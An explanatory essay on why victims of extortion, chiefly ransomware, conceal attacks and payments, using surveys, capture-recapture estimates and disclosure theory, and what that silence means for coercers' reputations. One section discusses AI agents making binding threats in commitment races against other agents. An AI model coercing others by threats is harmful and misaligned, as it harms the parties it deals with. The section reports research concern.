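# Why Victims of Extortion Conceal It, and What Their Silence Does to the Coercer's Reputation

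## Extortion, reputation and who learns of a concession

Extortion is demanding a concession by threatening harm that the victim has a right to be spared. The coercer, the party that makes the threat, may be a criminal gang, a firm, a state or an AI agent. The concession may be money, data, an approval or a better deal. Many victims who give in tell nobody, and their silence matters to people who have never met the coercer. A common reason for expecting powerful parties not to extort is that others would find out and stop dealing with them, but that can happen only if somebody discloses the extortion.

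### What counts as extortion

The Hobbs Act, a US federal statute, defines extortion as obtaining property from another person with that person's consent, "induced by wrongful use of actual or threatened force, violence, or fear". Consent separates extortion from robbery, because the victim hands over the property after deciding that the alternative is worse. The fear may be of economic as well as physical harm, according to the model jury instructions of the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court (*Hobbs Act Extortion and Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 1951)*). The statute is narrower than ordinary usage because it covers only property. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), a man whose firm managed an investment fund had tried to force a state lawyer to recommend investing public pension money in it. The Supreme Court held that such a recommendation is not property that anyone can obtain. The wider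 meaning is more useful for studying bargaining, since an approval extracted by threats is as much a concession as a payment is.

Writers on game theory analyze extortion by comparing the threat with what would have happened without it. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she had left him alone, he would have kept his $10,000. If he pays, he has $9,000 left, and if he refuses and she means it, he has nothing. Another essay, *extortion and trade negotiations*, points out that ordinary bargaining also involves threats, because every offer carries an implied threat to walk away. But a buyer whose seller walks away is back where he started, while Bob ends up worse off than if Alice had never turned up.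 He would much prefer that she couldn't make a credible threat.

People can disagree about the baseline, though. In the Ninth Circuit case *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc.* (2014), small business owners alleged that the review site Yelp had manipulated their reviews to push them into buying advertising. The court rejected the claim, holding that such economic pressure is extortion only if the target already had a right to be free of the threatened harm, or if the other side had no right to seek payment for the service. If the allegation was true, the owners were worse off than if Yelp had left their reviews alone, which looks much like extortion on the game-theoretic test but was not extortion in law. A firm that publicly complains of pressure from a platform or supplier therefore cannot count on listeners to agree that the pressure was wrongful.

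Blackmail is extortion in which the threatened harm is the release of a secret. It fits the general definition awkwardly, because revealing a true and embarrassing fact is usually legal, while demanding money to keep quiet about it is usually a crime. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, argues that the threat should be criminal for the same reason as stalking and harassment: it is likely to cause the victim especially great fear and anxiety. Disclosure can do that too, but in that case society gives more weight to free speech. On this view, the victim has a right to be spared the threat, if not the disclosure. Blackmail also gives victims a distinct reason to stay silent, because telling others about the demand may reveal the secret.

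Someone who pays a bribe gets better treatment than they are due and commits an offence along with the official, whereas someone who pays an extorting official is a victim trying to avoid worse treatment than they are due. *Bribery versus Extortion* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, makes this distinction but acknowledges that it blurs when officials want money for work they already have a duty to do. Most bribes in Nigeria are of this kind, and officials ask for them. US law blurs the distinction further, because an official who knowingly accepts a payment in return for official acts commits extortion "under color of official right" even without making a threat. People who have paid may therefore not know whether going to the police would mean reporting a crime against them or confessing to one of their own.

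### One ransom payment, from threat to settlement

The best-documented modern form of extortion is ransomware, an attack that locks an organisation's data or systems and demands payment for their release. As organisations improved their backups, they had less need to buy the key to their locked files. Gangs responded by copying sensitive data before locking it and threatening to publish the copy. *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025), a paper on the abuse of a file-sharing network, describes this method, which is usually called double extortion. Gangs generally carry out the second threat on a leak site, a web page where they name victims and publish stolen data, mostly from victims who did not pay. Double extortion thus adds something close to blackmail to an ordinary ransom, because the victim is also paying for the gang's silence.

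Suppose a ransomware gang attacks a mid-sized manufacturer. The gang is often two parties, an operator who develops and runs the ransomware and an affiliate who leases it, breaks in and deals with the victim. The manufacturer's staff find a ransom note on their screens. They call in incident response specialists, and their insurer if they have one, though Brammer (2022) notes in *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* that most victims do not. They can ask the police whether anyone has a decryption key for this strain, but in the vast majority of cases nobody does.

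If the managers want to explore paying, they often hire a negotiator (Cable, Gray and McCoy, *Showing the Receipts*, 2024). The negotiator agrees a price with the affiliate, often on a payment portal that the gang runs. The manufacturer's bank sends ordinary money to the negotiator or to an exchange, which converts it into cryptocurrency that goes to the gang's wallet. The operator and affiliate split the cryptocurrency and then launder it. At LockBit, a large group whose servers police seized in February 2024, the affiliate kept 80 per cent.

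By this point quite a few people know about the payment, but most of them work for the victim or the gang. The outsiders whose opinions could change anyone's future conduct are police, investors, customers, other coercers and other possible victims. Some of these groups are more likely to find out than others.

| Stage | Who handles it | Who else could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The victim's staff, incident responders, sometimes an insurer | Police, if the victim asks for help; customers, if deliveries stop; all five audiences, if the gang puts the name on its leak site |
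| Negotiation | Negotiator, affiliate, operator | Other coercers, since affiliates move between gangs and take what they know with them |
| Payment | Bank, exchange, negotiator | Police, if the bank or exchange recognises a ransom and reports it; investors, if the firm discloses the cost |
| Laundering | Exchanges, and "mixers" that blend many users' coins | Police and analysts who follow the money |
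| Afterwards | The gang, which keeps records | All five audiences, if the records leak or a journalist gets the story |

Ransoms paid in Bitcoin are recorded on a public ledger that shows addresses and amounts but no names. Cable and colleagues reasoned that gangs cover their tracks after a payment, while negotiators have less reason to hide what happens just before one. Starting from a cluster of addresses that probably belonged to a single negotiator, they identified 465 likely ransom addresses that had received $401 million. They also searched outward from known payments, which brought their total of previously unreported ransoms to nearly $700 million. Outsiders can therefore establish that somebody paid, when, and roughly how much, but this does not help a customer find out whether a particular supplier paid.

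Victims' names can also leak from the coercer's side. In 2025 intruders broke into a LockBit administration system and released its database. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes the contents, which included negotiation chats, victim records and Bitcoin addresses. Some of the group's passwords were easy to guess, such as "Lockbit123". Any victim in those files who had settled quietly had relied on the group's weak security to keep the settlement secret.

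### What the news does to each side

A coercer has three reputations, which do not rise and fall together. The reputation for carrying out threats is others' belief that the coercer will do the harm if refused. It takes effort to build because, once a victim has refused, the coercer usually loses something and gains nothing by doing the harm. The economist Dal Bó and co-authors model a corrupt judge who faces a series of defendants. She has reason to sentence a defendant who refuses to pay a bribe more harshly than deserved, because later defendants then take the threat seriously. *Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) models a source of credibility other than reputation, in which a gang invests in advance an amount that its potential victims are unsure of. In that model, extortion occurs when there are many potential victims but not when there are few.

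The reputation for keeping promises is others' belief that the coercer will leave a victim alone once paid. SentinelOne's *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*, which summarises a talk by the researcher Max Smeets, reports that ransomware gangs, unlike most hackers, publicise their attacks, partly so that future victims will trust them to hand over the key and delete the stolen data. LockBit lost that trust when the police who seized its servers revealed that it had often kept data it had promised to delete. According to Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*, Smeets counted 80 affiliates who had received ransoms before the takedown, while the revived group collected only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025. The two figures count different things over periods of different length, and the police had wrecked the group's equipment as well as its reputation, so nobody can say how much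 of the decline came from lost trust.

A coercer has a reputation for preying on others when people believe that dealing with it exposes them to threats. A ransomware gang can largely ignore this reputation because it has no honest customers to lose. For a firm or state with other business to do, it may be the most damaging of the three reputations.

One piece of news can push these beliefs in different directions. For example, a software company that runs patient records for several hundred clinics threatens to lock one of them out, in breach of contract, unless the clinic pays triple. The clinic pays. Six months later the company demands more, the clinic refuses, and the company locks it out. When the news comes out, the other clinics now believe the company's threats but doubt that paying would make it leave them alone. Clinics that have not yet signed a contract choose another supplier.

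Victims also have a reputation to protect, both with other coercers and with the public. A known payer is a victim that other coercers believe has given in before. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000 if it makes further threats more likely. Victims also worry about looking careless or weak to customers and investors. Smeets compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid with coverage of 100 that refused, and found that the payers were more likely to have a story written about them. According to the security news site WeLiveSecurity, his explanation is that the payment itself becomes news and suggests the company has lost control. The result is preliminary, and Smeets plans further work to test it.

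### The argument that reputation restrains coercion

The argument starts with a party that expects to deal with many others over time, such as a supplier with many customers, each of whom can choose whether to deal with it and on what terms. If it coerces one of them and the rest find out, some will leave, and others will stay but ask for guarantees or prepare to resist. When the business it would lose is worth more than what it could extract from the victim, it does better to leave the victim alone. For example, a supplier that could extract $1 million from one customer, but would lose $5 million of other business if the rest found out, has a strong reason not to coerce, provided it expects them to find out.

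Victims also have a reputational reason to refuse, since giving in may attract other coercers. A pupil will keep his lunch money if he thinks that handing it over will bring every bully in the school to him. Some would-be victims try to strengthen this reason by announcing that they will never pay, as the United States does with ransom demands from terrorists, so that they would lose credibility by giving in. Secrecy weakens both the coercer's reason to hold back and the victim's reason to refuse. The coercer keeps its other business, and a victim who can pay secretly has less to fear from other coercers.

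These effects on reputation depend on somebody reporting the coercion, and few people are likely to do so. A supplier that extorts one customer will not tell the next. Negotiators and lawyers work for the victim, who is often the only witness with proof, such as a note, a message or the memory of a telephone call. A successful threat is also less visible than a failed one because the threatened harm never happens. Outsiders notice a contract on poor terms, or nothing at all. When a victim refuses and the coercer carries out the threat, the damage may be obvious to everyone, and leak sites are designed to make it public. Other things being equal, the public record should therefore lean towards punished refusals, which help a coercer's reputation for carrying out threats. This may not always hold, since Smeets found that payers attracted more press than refusers.

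The argument is also used in discussions of how AI agents will bargain with one another. One concern there is a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself to a tough stance before the others do, like two drivers heading for a collision who each try to be first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. Whoever commits first dictates terms, but if both drivers throw out the wheel at once, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, worries that AI systems able to make binding commitments could similarly lock in incompatible demands.

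In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) thought that reputation usually keeps such behaviour in check when the stakes are ordinary. He doubted it would among very advanced AI systems, partly because their threats could be more devastating and partly because they might not believe that other powerful agents were waiting to exploit any sign of weakness. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, are more hopeful about reputation and propose giving each agent a unique identifier, so that its record carries over from one deal to the next. But they call reputation "dual-use", since an agent could also become known for carrying out threats that harm itself too, though it would have to bear that harm and escape punishment. An identifier can link a coerced deal to the agent that forced it only if someone who knows about the threat records it.

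## How often victims stay silent and the reasons they give

Most figures on silent victims come from asking them whether they told the police. But a firm can tell the police and not the public, admit the attack publicly without warning the gang's likely next targets, or tell everyone about the attack but hide that it paid. Surveys tend to mix up these four kinds of silence. Silence towards the police mainly lowers the coercer's risk of arrest. Silence towards the public and other possible targets keeps the coercer from becoming known for preying on others, and silence about the payment also keeps the victim from becoming known as a payer.

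A victim can report an attack to an official body and still keep it from the public. Somebody asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, for a list of the companies that had reported ransomware attacks to it in 2025. The ICO refused in its reply, *IC-500986-X7L6* (2026), so the companies' customers could not find out about the attacks by asking the regulator.

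### Counting attacks that nobody reported

Criminologists estimate the number of hidden crimes with a method biologists use to count animals they cannot see. Suppose two organisations each keep an incomplete list of attacks. If being on one list does not affect an attack's chance of being on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's attacks as of all attacks. If the lists contain n1 and n2 attacks, the overlap is the number on both, and N is the unknown total, then overlap / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / overlap. A small overlap between two long lists implies that many attacks are on neither.

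Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to Dutch businesses for 2019 to 2022. They used company name, size and date to match police reports, the case files of the country's leading incident response firm, and names from leak sites, and identified 477 separate attacks.

In their figures for large firms (more than 250 employees), for example, police records held 48 attacks and leak sites held 19, with 10 on both. The formula gives 48 × 19 / 10, or about 91 attacks in total. The two lists together contain 57, so about 34 would appear on neither.

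The formula assumes that the lists are independent, which is its weak point. The incident response firm had 11 of the large-firm attacks, and 10 of those were also in police records. Putting these two lists into the formula gives 48 × 11 / 10, or about 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 already known. Victims who called in the responders were evidently more likely than others to go to the police, so the lists overlapped too much and the formula undercounted. With a third list, Meurs and colleagues could fit a model that allows for links between pairs of lists, and the one they chose includes a link between the police and the responders.

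That model estimates 138 attacks on large firms (95 per cent interval roughly 112 to 180) and 219 on medium firms, those with 51 to 250 employees (roughly 186 to 278). For small firms it estimates about 2,700 attacks, including the 332 on the lists, but the number missing from the lists could be anywhere from 1,300 to 7,100. The researchers call the small-firm estimate unreliable.

Roughly two-thirds of these attacks on large and medium firms never reached the police. In the breakdown by Meurs and colleagues, police records held 48 of an estimated 138 attacks on large firms and 75 of an estimated 219 on medium ones, or about 35 and 34 per cent. Given the uncertainty in the totals, the police share could be anywhere from 27 per cent to a little over 40. Their abstract gives the share known to police as 41.4 per cent for large firms and 40.2 per cent for medium ones, but those percentages count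 attacks on any of the three lists (57 and 88), not just those in police records.

The share of attacks that appear in police records could also be lower. When Meurs and colleagues added a link between police records and leak sites to their model, the estimated number of attacks missing from all three lists roughly doubled, and the police share fell to about 21 per cent for both sizes of firm. Two standard tests of model fit give conflicting results on whether the link belongs in the model. Meurs and colleagues attribute the increase to erratic data on small firms, because the estimates returned to their earlier levels when they left those firms out.

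There is still reason to suspect such a link, because victims who pay seldom appear on leak sites and may also avoid the police, perhaps because they are uneasy about having paid. Both lists would then miss many of the same victims, a disproportionate number of them payers, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

In a Statistics Netherlands survey, 48 per cent of the large firms that had suffered a ransomware attack in 2021 or 2022 said they had told the police, as did 43 per cent of the medium firms and 25 per cent of the small ones. These rates are higher than those from the lists, but the survey also found more than twice as many attacks per year, affecting 3.2 per cent of large firms rather than the 1.3 per cent estimated from the lists. Meurs and colleagues suggest that respondents may have counted failed attempts, or attacks on a supplier that affected them indirectly.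 If they did not, police records hold well under a third of the attacks on large firms, even though 48 per cent of the large firms attacked said they had told the police.

### What small firms say they would do, and what they did

*To report or not to report* (Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2025) surveyed Dutch freelancers and small and medium-sized firms in autumn 2023. It showed 2,496 people who had never been victims a mock ransom note and a payment site with a running timer, and asked what they would do. Of these, 92.2 per cent said they would contact the police. Among 189 people who had been through a real attack, 17.5 per cent had contacted the police, even though asking for advice counted as contact. Eight people, or 4.2 per cent, had made an official report. By comparison, 60.8 per cent had turned to a cybersecurity firm or IT provider, and 27.5 per cent had contacted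 no organisation at all.

The gap may exist partly because the imaginary attack was worse than most of the real ones. The mock demand was for 1 or 25 per cent of annual turnover, half the participants were told they had no backup, and half faced a threat to publish stolen data. Nine in ten of the real victims had a backup, and only 15 per cent had received a threat to leak data. Of those who gave a figure for their costs other than the ransom, 87 per cent had lost less than €5,000. But this can't be the whole explanation, because changing the size of the ransom, the backup or the leak threat did not significantly change people's intention to call the police. Another possible reason is that reporting a crime is much harder than saying one would.

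Matthijsse and colleagues asked the victims who had not contacted the police what their main reason was. The table groups some of the less common answers together.

| Main reason for not contacting the police | Number of victims | Share of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved it alone or with another party's help | 78 | 49.4% |
| The police would do nothing about it | 29 | 18.4% |
| Too much effort, not important, or a matter for another agency | 15 | 9.5% |
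| Police lack the knowledge, lack of trust in them, or they would not take the report | 13 | 8.2% |
| It was the victim's own fault | 7 | 4.4% |
| Ashamed that the company had been a victim | 3 | 1.9% |
| Afraid of damage to reputation | 1 | 0.6% |
| Afraid of revenge | 1 | 0.6% |
| Ashamed that the company had paid | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 11 | 7.0% |

Only four of the 158 victims gave reputation or shame as their reason, though commentators often cite reputation as the explanation. The figure somewhat understates such worries because each victim could give only one reason. But non-victims who said they would not go to the police could tick any number of reasons, and only 4.6 per cent of them ticked reputational damage.

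The survey's sample is a bigger problem. Someone determined to hide an attack can deny it in a survey, and Matthijsse and colleagues acknowledge that some victims may have been counted as non-victims for this reason. Nearly half of the victims were freelancers, who have no shareholders and little press coverage to worry about. Only 13 of the 189 victims had paid, so the survey provides almost no evidence on whether payers are more secretive. The results are compatible with payers having anywhere from about 3 per cent of other victims' odds of contacting the police to nearly six times those odds. The answer "Solved it with another party's help" could also describe a payment, if a victim paid through a negotiator and got the files back.

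The same project covered 856 victims who were private citizens. Most of them did not pay either, and fewer than one in three victims contacted the police, according to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*.

### What victims say at greater length

Interviews can reveal motives that tick-box surveys miss. *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) draws on text-based online interviews with 33 Australian victims. Most of the attacks were on people's private devices, and the typical demand was for several hundred dollars. Few victims reported to the police or to Scamwatch, an official scam-reporting service. Most told someone, usually a friend, colleague or relative who knew about computers, and they generally did so even when the ransom note forbade it. One victim called two adult sons who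 worked in the computer industry. They wiped the machine and recovered most of the files from a backup, which left little for the police to do.

Several others asked nobody for help. One blamed themselves for being silly enough to click on a link. Another did not know who could help, and a third thought the police would not act unless the attack was extremely severe or affected many people. Self-blame may be more common than the Dutch table suggests, but 33 people are too few to show how common. Unlike victims worried about their reputation, those who feel foolish may keep quiet even when the listener could do no harm with the news, and they would probably not describe their silence as a strategy.

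Only one of the 33 participants admitted paying. This person had lost work files, was in great distress, and paid against a friend's advice. The payment was not a complete secret, since the friend at least knew the victim was considering it. Voce and Morgan warn that some participants may have held back, particularly if the attack involved their workplace or they felt responsible for it. The interviewers did not know participants' identities, which should have made it easier to admit paying, but there is no way to tell whether the other 32 had all refused.

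### The British figures

Official UK counts of ransomware reports differ considerably. City of London Police says that Report Fraud, the national reporting service it runs, received reports from 323 organisations between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 175 were small or medium-sized. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, received 620 reports in 2025. Victims have no general duty to tell the police, according to the news site The Record. Data protection law does require organisations to tell the ICO about many breaches of personal data, which probably explains why it hears from more of them.

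Both numbers are far below the estimate from the government's own survey. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) estimates that about 9,000 businesses and 1,000 charities suffered a ransomware crime within a year, which would mean that the police heard from about 3 per cent of victims. That percentage is rough, because the business estimate rests on perhaps 15 of the 2,112 firms interviewed and the periods do not match exactly. But even if the survey overstates the number of victims threefold, only about one in ten went to Report Fraud.

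This is much lower than the 35 per cent for large and medium Dutch firms, but the two findings are compatible because most British businesses are very small, and small victims seldom report. Meurs and colleagues cite earlier work finding that between 2.8 and 5.1 per cent of victims went to the police after attacks by Deadbolt, a strain of ransomware aimed mainly at individuals and small businesses.

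The 323 organisations in the British police figures reported total losses of around £270,000, or about £840 each, which is very little given that a single ransom can run to millions. City of London Police think the real losses are much higher, because a business that admits to paying might seem to be supporting crime or breaking compliance rules. If they are right, some victims report the attack but leave out the payment. The police offer no measurement to support this, however, and some of the organisations may have lost nothing they could put a price on, or reported before they knew the cost. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses fear stigma of ransomware* attributes the low number of reports itself to fear of stigma, especially among those who paid. The police figures cannot show this, because they don't include the reasons of organisations that never reported.

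DSIT and the Home Office heard much the same reasons as the Dutch researchers. Among businesses that had not reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside, 72 per cent said it was not significant enough to report, 10 per cent did not know whom to tell, and 5 per cent thought reporting would make no difference. These answers cover breaches of every kind, most of them phishing emails, so they are weaker evidence about ransomware than the Dutch answers.

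Among businesses in the survey that reported a breach to anyone beyond their IT provider or parent company, 26 per cent told their bank, 8 per cent told suppliers or business partners, and 5 per cent told customers. Only 1 per cent told a trade association, and 1 per cent told the official partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, though these two channels are the most likely to reach other possible targets. Victims who report a breach therefore mostly tell organisations that can help them, and a bank that blocks a payment has no reason to warn the victim's competitors.

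### Why counts of "undisclosed" attacks are weaker evidence

Security companies often publish much larger and more up-to-date numbers. They commonly count the names on leak sites, subtract the victims that have publicly confirmed an attack, and call the rest undisclosed. This measures public silence at best, and it leaves out most of the victims who paid. According to Meurs and colleagues, some gangs concentrate on prominent victims to boost their reputation, while others lack the resources to publish every case. Gangs may also exaggerate, and security companies that sell protection benefit from large numbers.

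A victim that is absent from the news may still have told someone about the attack. In the Dutch data, leak sites named 40 large and medium firms, and 24 of them were in police records. A count based on press coverage could easily have listed many of those 24 as having hidden the attack. The police also knew of 99 attacks on large and medium firms that did not appear on any leak site.

Recent British figures show how hard it is to infer a trend in victims' secrecy from either regulator reports or leak sites. Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, found that ransomware reports to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024 and 620 in 2025, with 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Over those nine months, the number of British organisations on leak sites rose, and by mid-November it had reached about 350, roughly 50 per cent more than the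 year before. Victims may have become more secretive, but ransomware reports could also have fallen with victims as open as before, if ICO staff used another heading for attacks that only steal data. The ICO decides how to label each incident, and it cautions in its guidance on the data that its categories are a best fit and that its way of entering them changes over time. It received a record 1,371 reports of cyber incidents of all kinds between July and September 2026, and Martin notes that most of them went into a catch-all category. A director at Sophos, the security company that supplied the leak-site figures, called such data an "imperfect metric".

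### How much of the silence is strategic

Most ordinary small victims who stay silent towards the police do not seem to do so for strategic reasons. In the Dutch survey, 59 per cent of those who did not go to the police gave a practical reason, mainly that the problem was already solved. Another 27 per cent doubted that the police were willing or able to help. Only 8 per cent named self-blame, shame, reputation or fear of revenge. Even if the true share were three times that, because some people had a second reason or were reluctant to admit such feelings, it would still be a minority.

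Victims need even less reason to keep quiet publicly. A freelancer who restores her files from a backup has nobody obvious to tell, and she would have to make a special effort to inform other possible targets. Her indifference is as useful to the coercer as another victim's fear, since in both cases nobody hears what happened. But she would probably talk if someone asked, whereas a frightened victim might not.

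This conclusion does not safely extend to payers, who matter most for the coercer's reputation because the extortion worked on them. A payer has more to hide than someone who restored a backup, and may worry about the law, customers and other coercers. The direct evidence on payers consists of 13 people in the Dutch survey, one Australian interviewee and an implausibly low British loss figure. Evidence on large companies is also thin. They report to the police more often than small ones do, but they have investors and customers who could punish them for speaking, and none of these surveys asked enough of them why they kept quiet.

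## Why firms hide breaches from investors, customers and regulators

Shareholders may sell when they hear that a large company has given in to extortion, so its managers have a motive for silence that most freelancers lack. But economic theory predicts that their silence should fail, because investors will suspect that a quiet firm is hiding something.

### Why silence should give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in 1981. Suppose investors know that three firms have each suffered a breach, and that one is now worth $100 million, another $80 million and the third $60 million. Each firm's managers know its value, but investors don't know which firm is which. A firm can prove its value at no cost, and it cannot get away with a lie.

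If all three firms keep quiet, investors will pay the average, $80 million, for each. The best firm is worth $100 million, so its managers disclose to raise its price by $20 million. The two firms still silent are worth $80 million and $60 million, and investors cut the price of both to $70 million. The managers of the $80 million firm can then gain $10 million by disclosing. The last firm gains nothing by staying silent, since investors can work out that it is worth $60 million.

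Economists call this process unravelling. With more firms it takes more rounds, but the result is the same. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, gives the general proof. Investors price each silent firm at the average value of all the silent firms. The best of them is worth more than that, so its managers always have a reason to disclose.

If this held for ransomware, a firm that had paid a small ransom would announce it, fearing that investors would otherwise assume it had paid a huge one. But this reasoning assumes that investors know there is something to announce, and they may not.

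### Hiding among firms that had no breach

Investors usually can't tell whether a quiet firm is hiding a breach or never had one. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of uncertainty prevents unravelling, the process in which investors assume the worst of silence and managers disclose bad news to avoid that suspicion. Managers with mildly bad news still disclose it, but those with worse news keep quiet because investors can't distinguish them from managers with nothing to report.

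Take 100 firms. Investors expect 60 of them to suffer a breach, with losses ranging evenly from zero to $30 million, and a firm that had no breach cannot prove it. Suppose the managers of breached firms disclose losses up to some threshold t and hide anything larger. Disclosing a loss of exactly t lowers the share value by t. Keeping quiet lowers it by whatever investors knock off every silent firm, which is the chance that a silent firm is hiding a breach times the average hidden loss. At the threshold the two must be equal:

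t = (chance that a silent firm is hiding a breach) × (average hidden loss)

In this example, firms disclose a breach if they lost less than $10 million. Of the 60 breached firms, 20 fall below that threshold and disclose, while the other 40 hide losses that average $20 million. The 40 firms that had no breach are also silent, so a silent firm has a 50 per cent chance of hiding a loss, and its expected loss is also $10 million.

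More generally, let q be the share of firms that suffer a breach and M the largest possible loss. The share of all firms that hide a breach is q(1 − t/M), the share that stay silent for either reason is 1 − qt/M, and the average hidden loss is (t + M)/2. Putting these into the equation gives qt² − 2Mt + qM² = 0, and so

t = M(1 − √(1 − q²)) / q

If investors are certain that a firm has been breached, q is 1 and the threshold equals M, so every firm discloses, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. If investors expect only one firm in ten to have been breached, the threshold falls to about $1.5 million and 95 per cent of breached firms keep quiet.

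Managers therefore disclose worse news when investors become more suspicious, as Jung and Kwon (1988) established for Dye's model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. In the example, the managers of a firm that had lost $8 million would stay silent while investors put the chance of a breach at 10 per cent, but would disclose the breach if a rumour raised it to 60. Such rumours can start with customers or with the hackers themselves. In 2013 the retailer Target disclosed a breach involving 40 million payment cards about three weeks after it happened, and only once customers and card companies had revealed it. In a breach of the networking site LinkedIn, the hackers published the stolen passwords. An extorted firm can guard against exposure by the hackers, who promise not to publish if it pays, so payment makes silence safer as well as more desirable.

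The model assumes that managers care only about today's share price. Smith notes that real managers forecast bad results more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. So the theory explains why firms might hide bad breaches, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

### What happened to share prices

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) were the first to test this theory on cyber-attacks. They studied 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the firm knew about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. They measured how each firm's share price moved after the news came out, minus the movement of the whole market.

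| How the news came out | Attacks | Price change after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| An outsider discovered what the firm had withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider discovered it and the firm treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the share-price falls for withheld attacks are too large to put down to chance. Investors do not seem to have suspected those firms beforehand, since the firms' shares had beaten the market by 1 per cent in the days before the discovery.

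Amir and colleagues then used the price falls to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In the example with 100 firms, disclosed losses range evenly from zero to the threshold, so they average $5 million, and doubling that average gives the threshold of $10 million. Dividing the threshold by the average hidden loss of $20 million gives the 50 per cent chance that a silent firm is hiding a breach. The same calculation with the 30-day price falls is 2 × 0.72 / 3.56, or about 40 per cent. By this estimate, managers disclose an attack only once investors see about a 40 per cent chance that one has occurred.

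The 40 per cent figure is fragile. The method gives a minimum of 20 per cent, and doubling it is correct only if losses are evenly spread. Using the firms' own estimates of damage instead of share prices gives 69 per cent. The 0.72 per cent fall in share prices used as the ratio's numerator could also be due to chance, though Amir and colleagues report that the ratio is reliably above zero.

The evidence that firms hid the worse attacks is somewhat stronger. On a severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3. Firms that withheld an attack later estimated the damage at 1.8 per cent of their market value on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for firms that disclosed. Neither difference is quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 32 firms gave a damage figure, but both differences are consistent with the share prices.

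About three quarters of the attacks involved access to confidential information, and the study did not separate out extortion. The sample could not have included ransoms that firms paid and nobody discovered.

### Whether the hiding itself cost anything

In the table, share prices fell five times as far when firms hid an attack, but hiding it may not account for the whole difference. If managers hide the worst attacks, those firms would have lost more even if they had disclosed at once. Investors may also punish the concealment, because it makes them doubt what else the managers have told them.

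Amir and colleagues tried to separate the effect of hiding an attack from the effect of the damage it caused. Among 38 firms that had published an estimate of their damage, the shares of those that had hidden the attack fell about 2.3 percentage points further over three days than the damage would explain. This looks like a penalty for hiding, but the evidence is weak, and over 30 days the extra fall could easily be chance. Firms that hid an attack may also understate the damage.

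In their second approach, Amir and colleagues used differences in state law to isolate the effect of hiding an attack. Some states require firms to notify the state attorney general of certain breaches, and firms incorporated in those states withheld 12 per cent of attacks, against 19 per cent elsewhere. State of incorporation should affect whether managers hide an attack but not how bad the attack is. With this approach, the penalty for hiding disappeared. The estimated effect was positive over three days and negative over 30 days, though the 30-day estimate was well within the range of chance.

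This result is weak evidence too. The 12 per cent represents only six attacks, and the estimate is imprecise, changing sign between three days and 30. State notification laws generally depend on where the affected customers live, so a company incorporated in Delaware with customers in California has much the same duties as a Californian one.

Being found out seems to hurt a firm's share price more than disclosing late. Shares of the twenty firms that waited at least two weeks before disclosing an attack themselves did no worse than those of firms that disclosed sooner. But when an outsider discovered an attack that a firm had known about for more than two weeks, its shares fell by 4.8 per cent on average, compared with 1.3 per cent when the firm had known for less time.

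Even a real penalty might not deter a manager who thinks only about the share price. Suppose an attack would cost 2 per cent of the firm's value if disclosed, and 4.3 per cent if hidden and then discovered. Hiding it has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of discovery is below 2 / 4.3, or about 47 per cent. The researchers roughly estimated that only about 5 per cent of the breaches that security firms had recorded in the average industry were publicly known. The share for listed companies is probably higher, because the records include private firms that investors weren't watching, but it would have to be many times higher for disclosure to have the lower expected cost.

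### After the 2023 disclosure rule

In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, began requiring listed companies to report material cyber incidents to investors. Companies report them under Item 1.05, a new heading on the form they use for urgent news. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company makes the initial judgement.

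Counting only filings under the new heading, Item 1.05, misses many incidents. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) describes a method that classifies filings by their content. It identified 309 filings about cyber incidents, only 48 of them under Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, about two thirds appeared under other headings, mostly the catch-all Item 8.01. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* links the move away from Item 1.05 to SEC guidance of May 2024, which told companies to keep that heading for incidents they had to report. Using Item 8.01 is not necessarily evasion, since a company that does so has still told the public.

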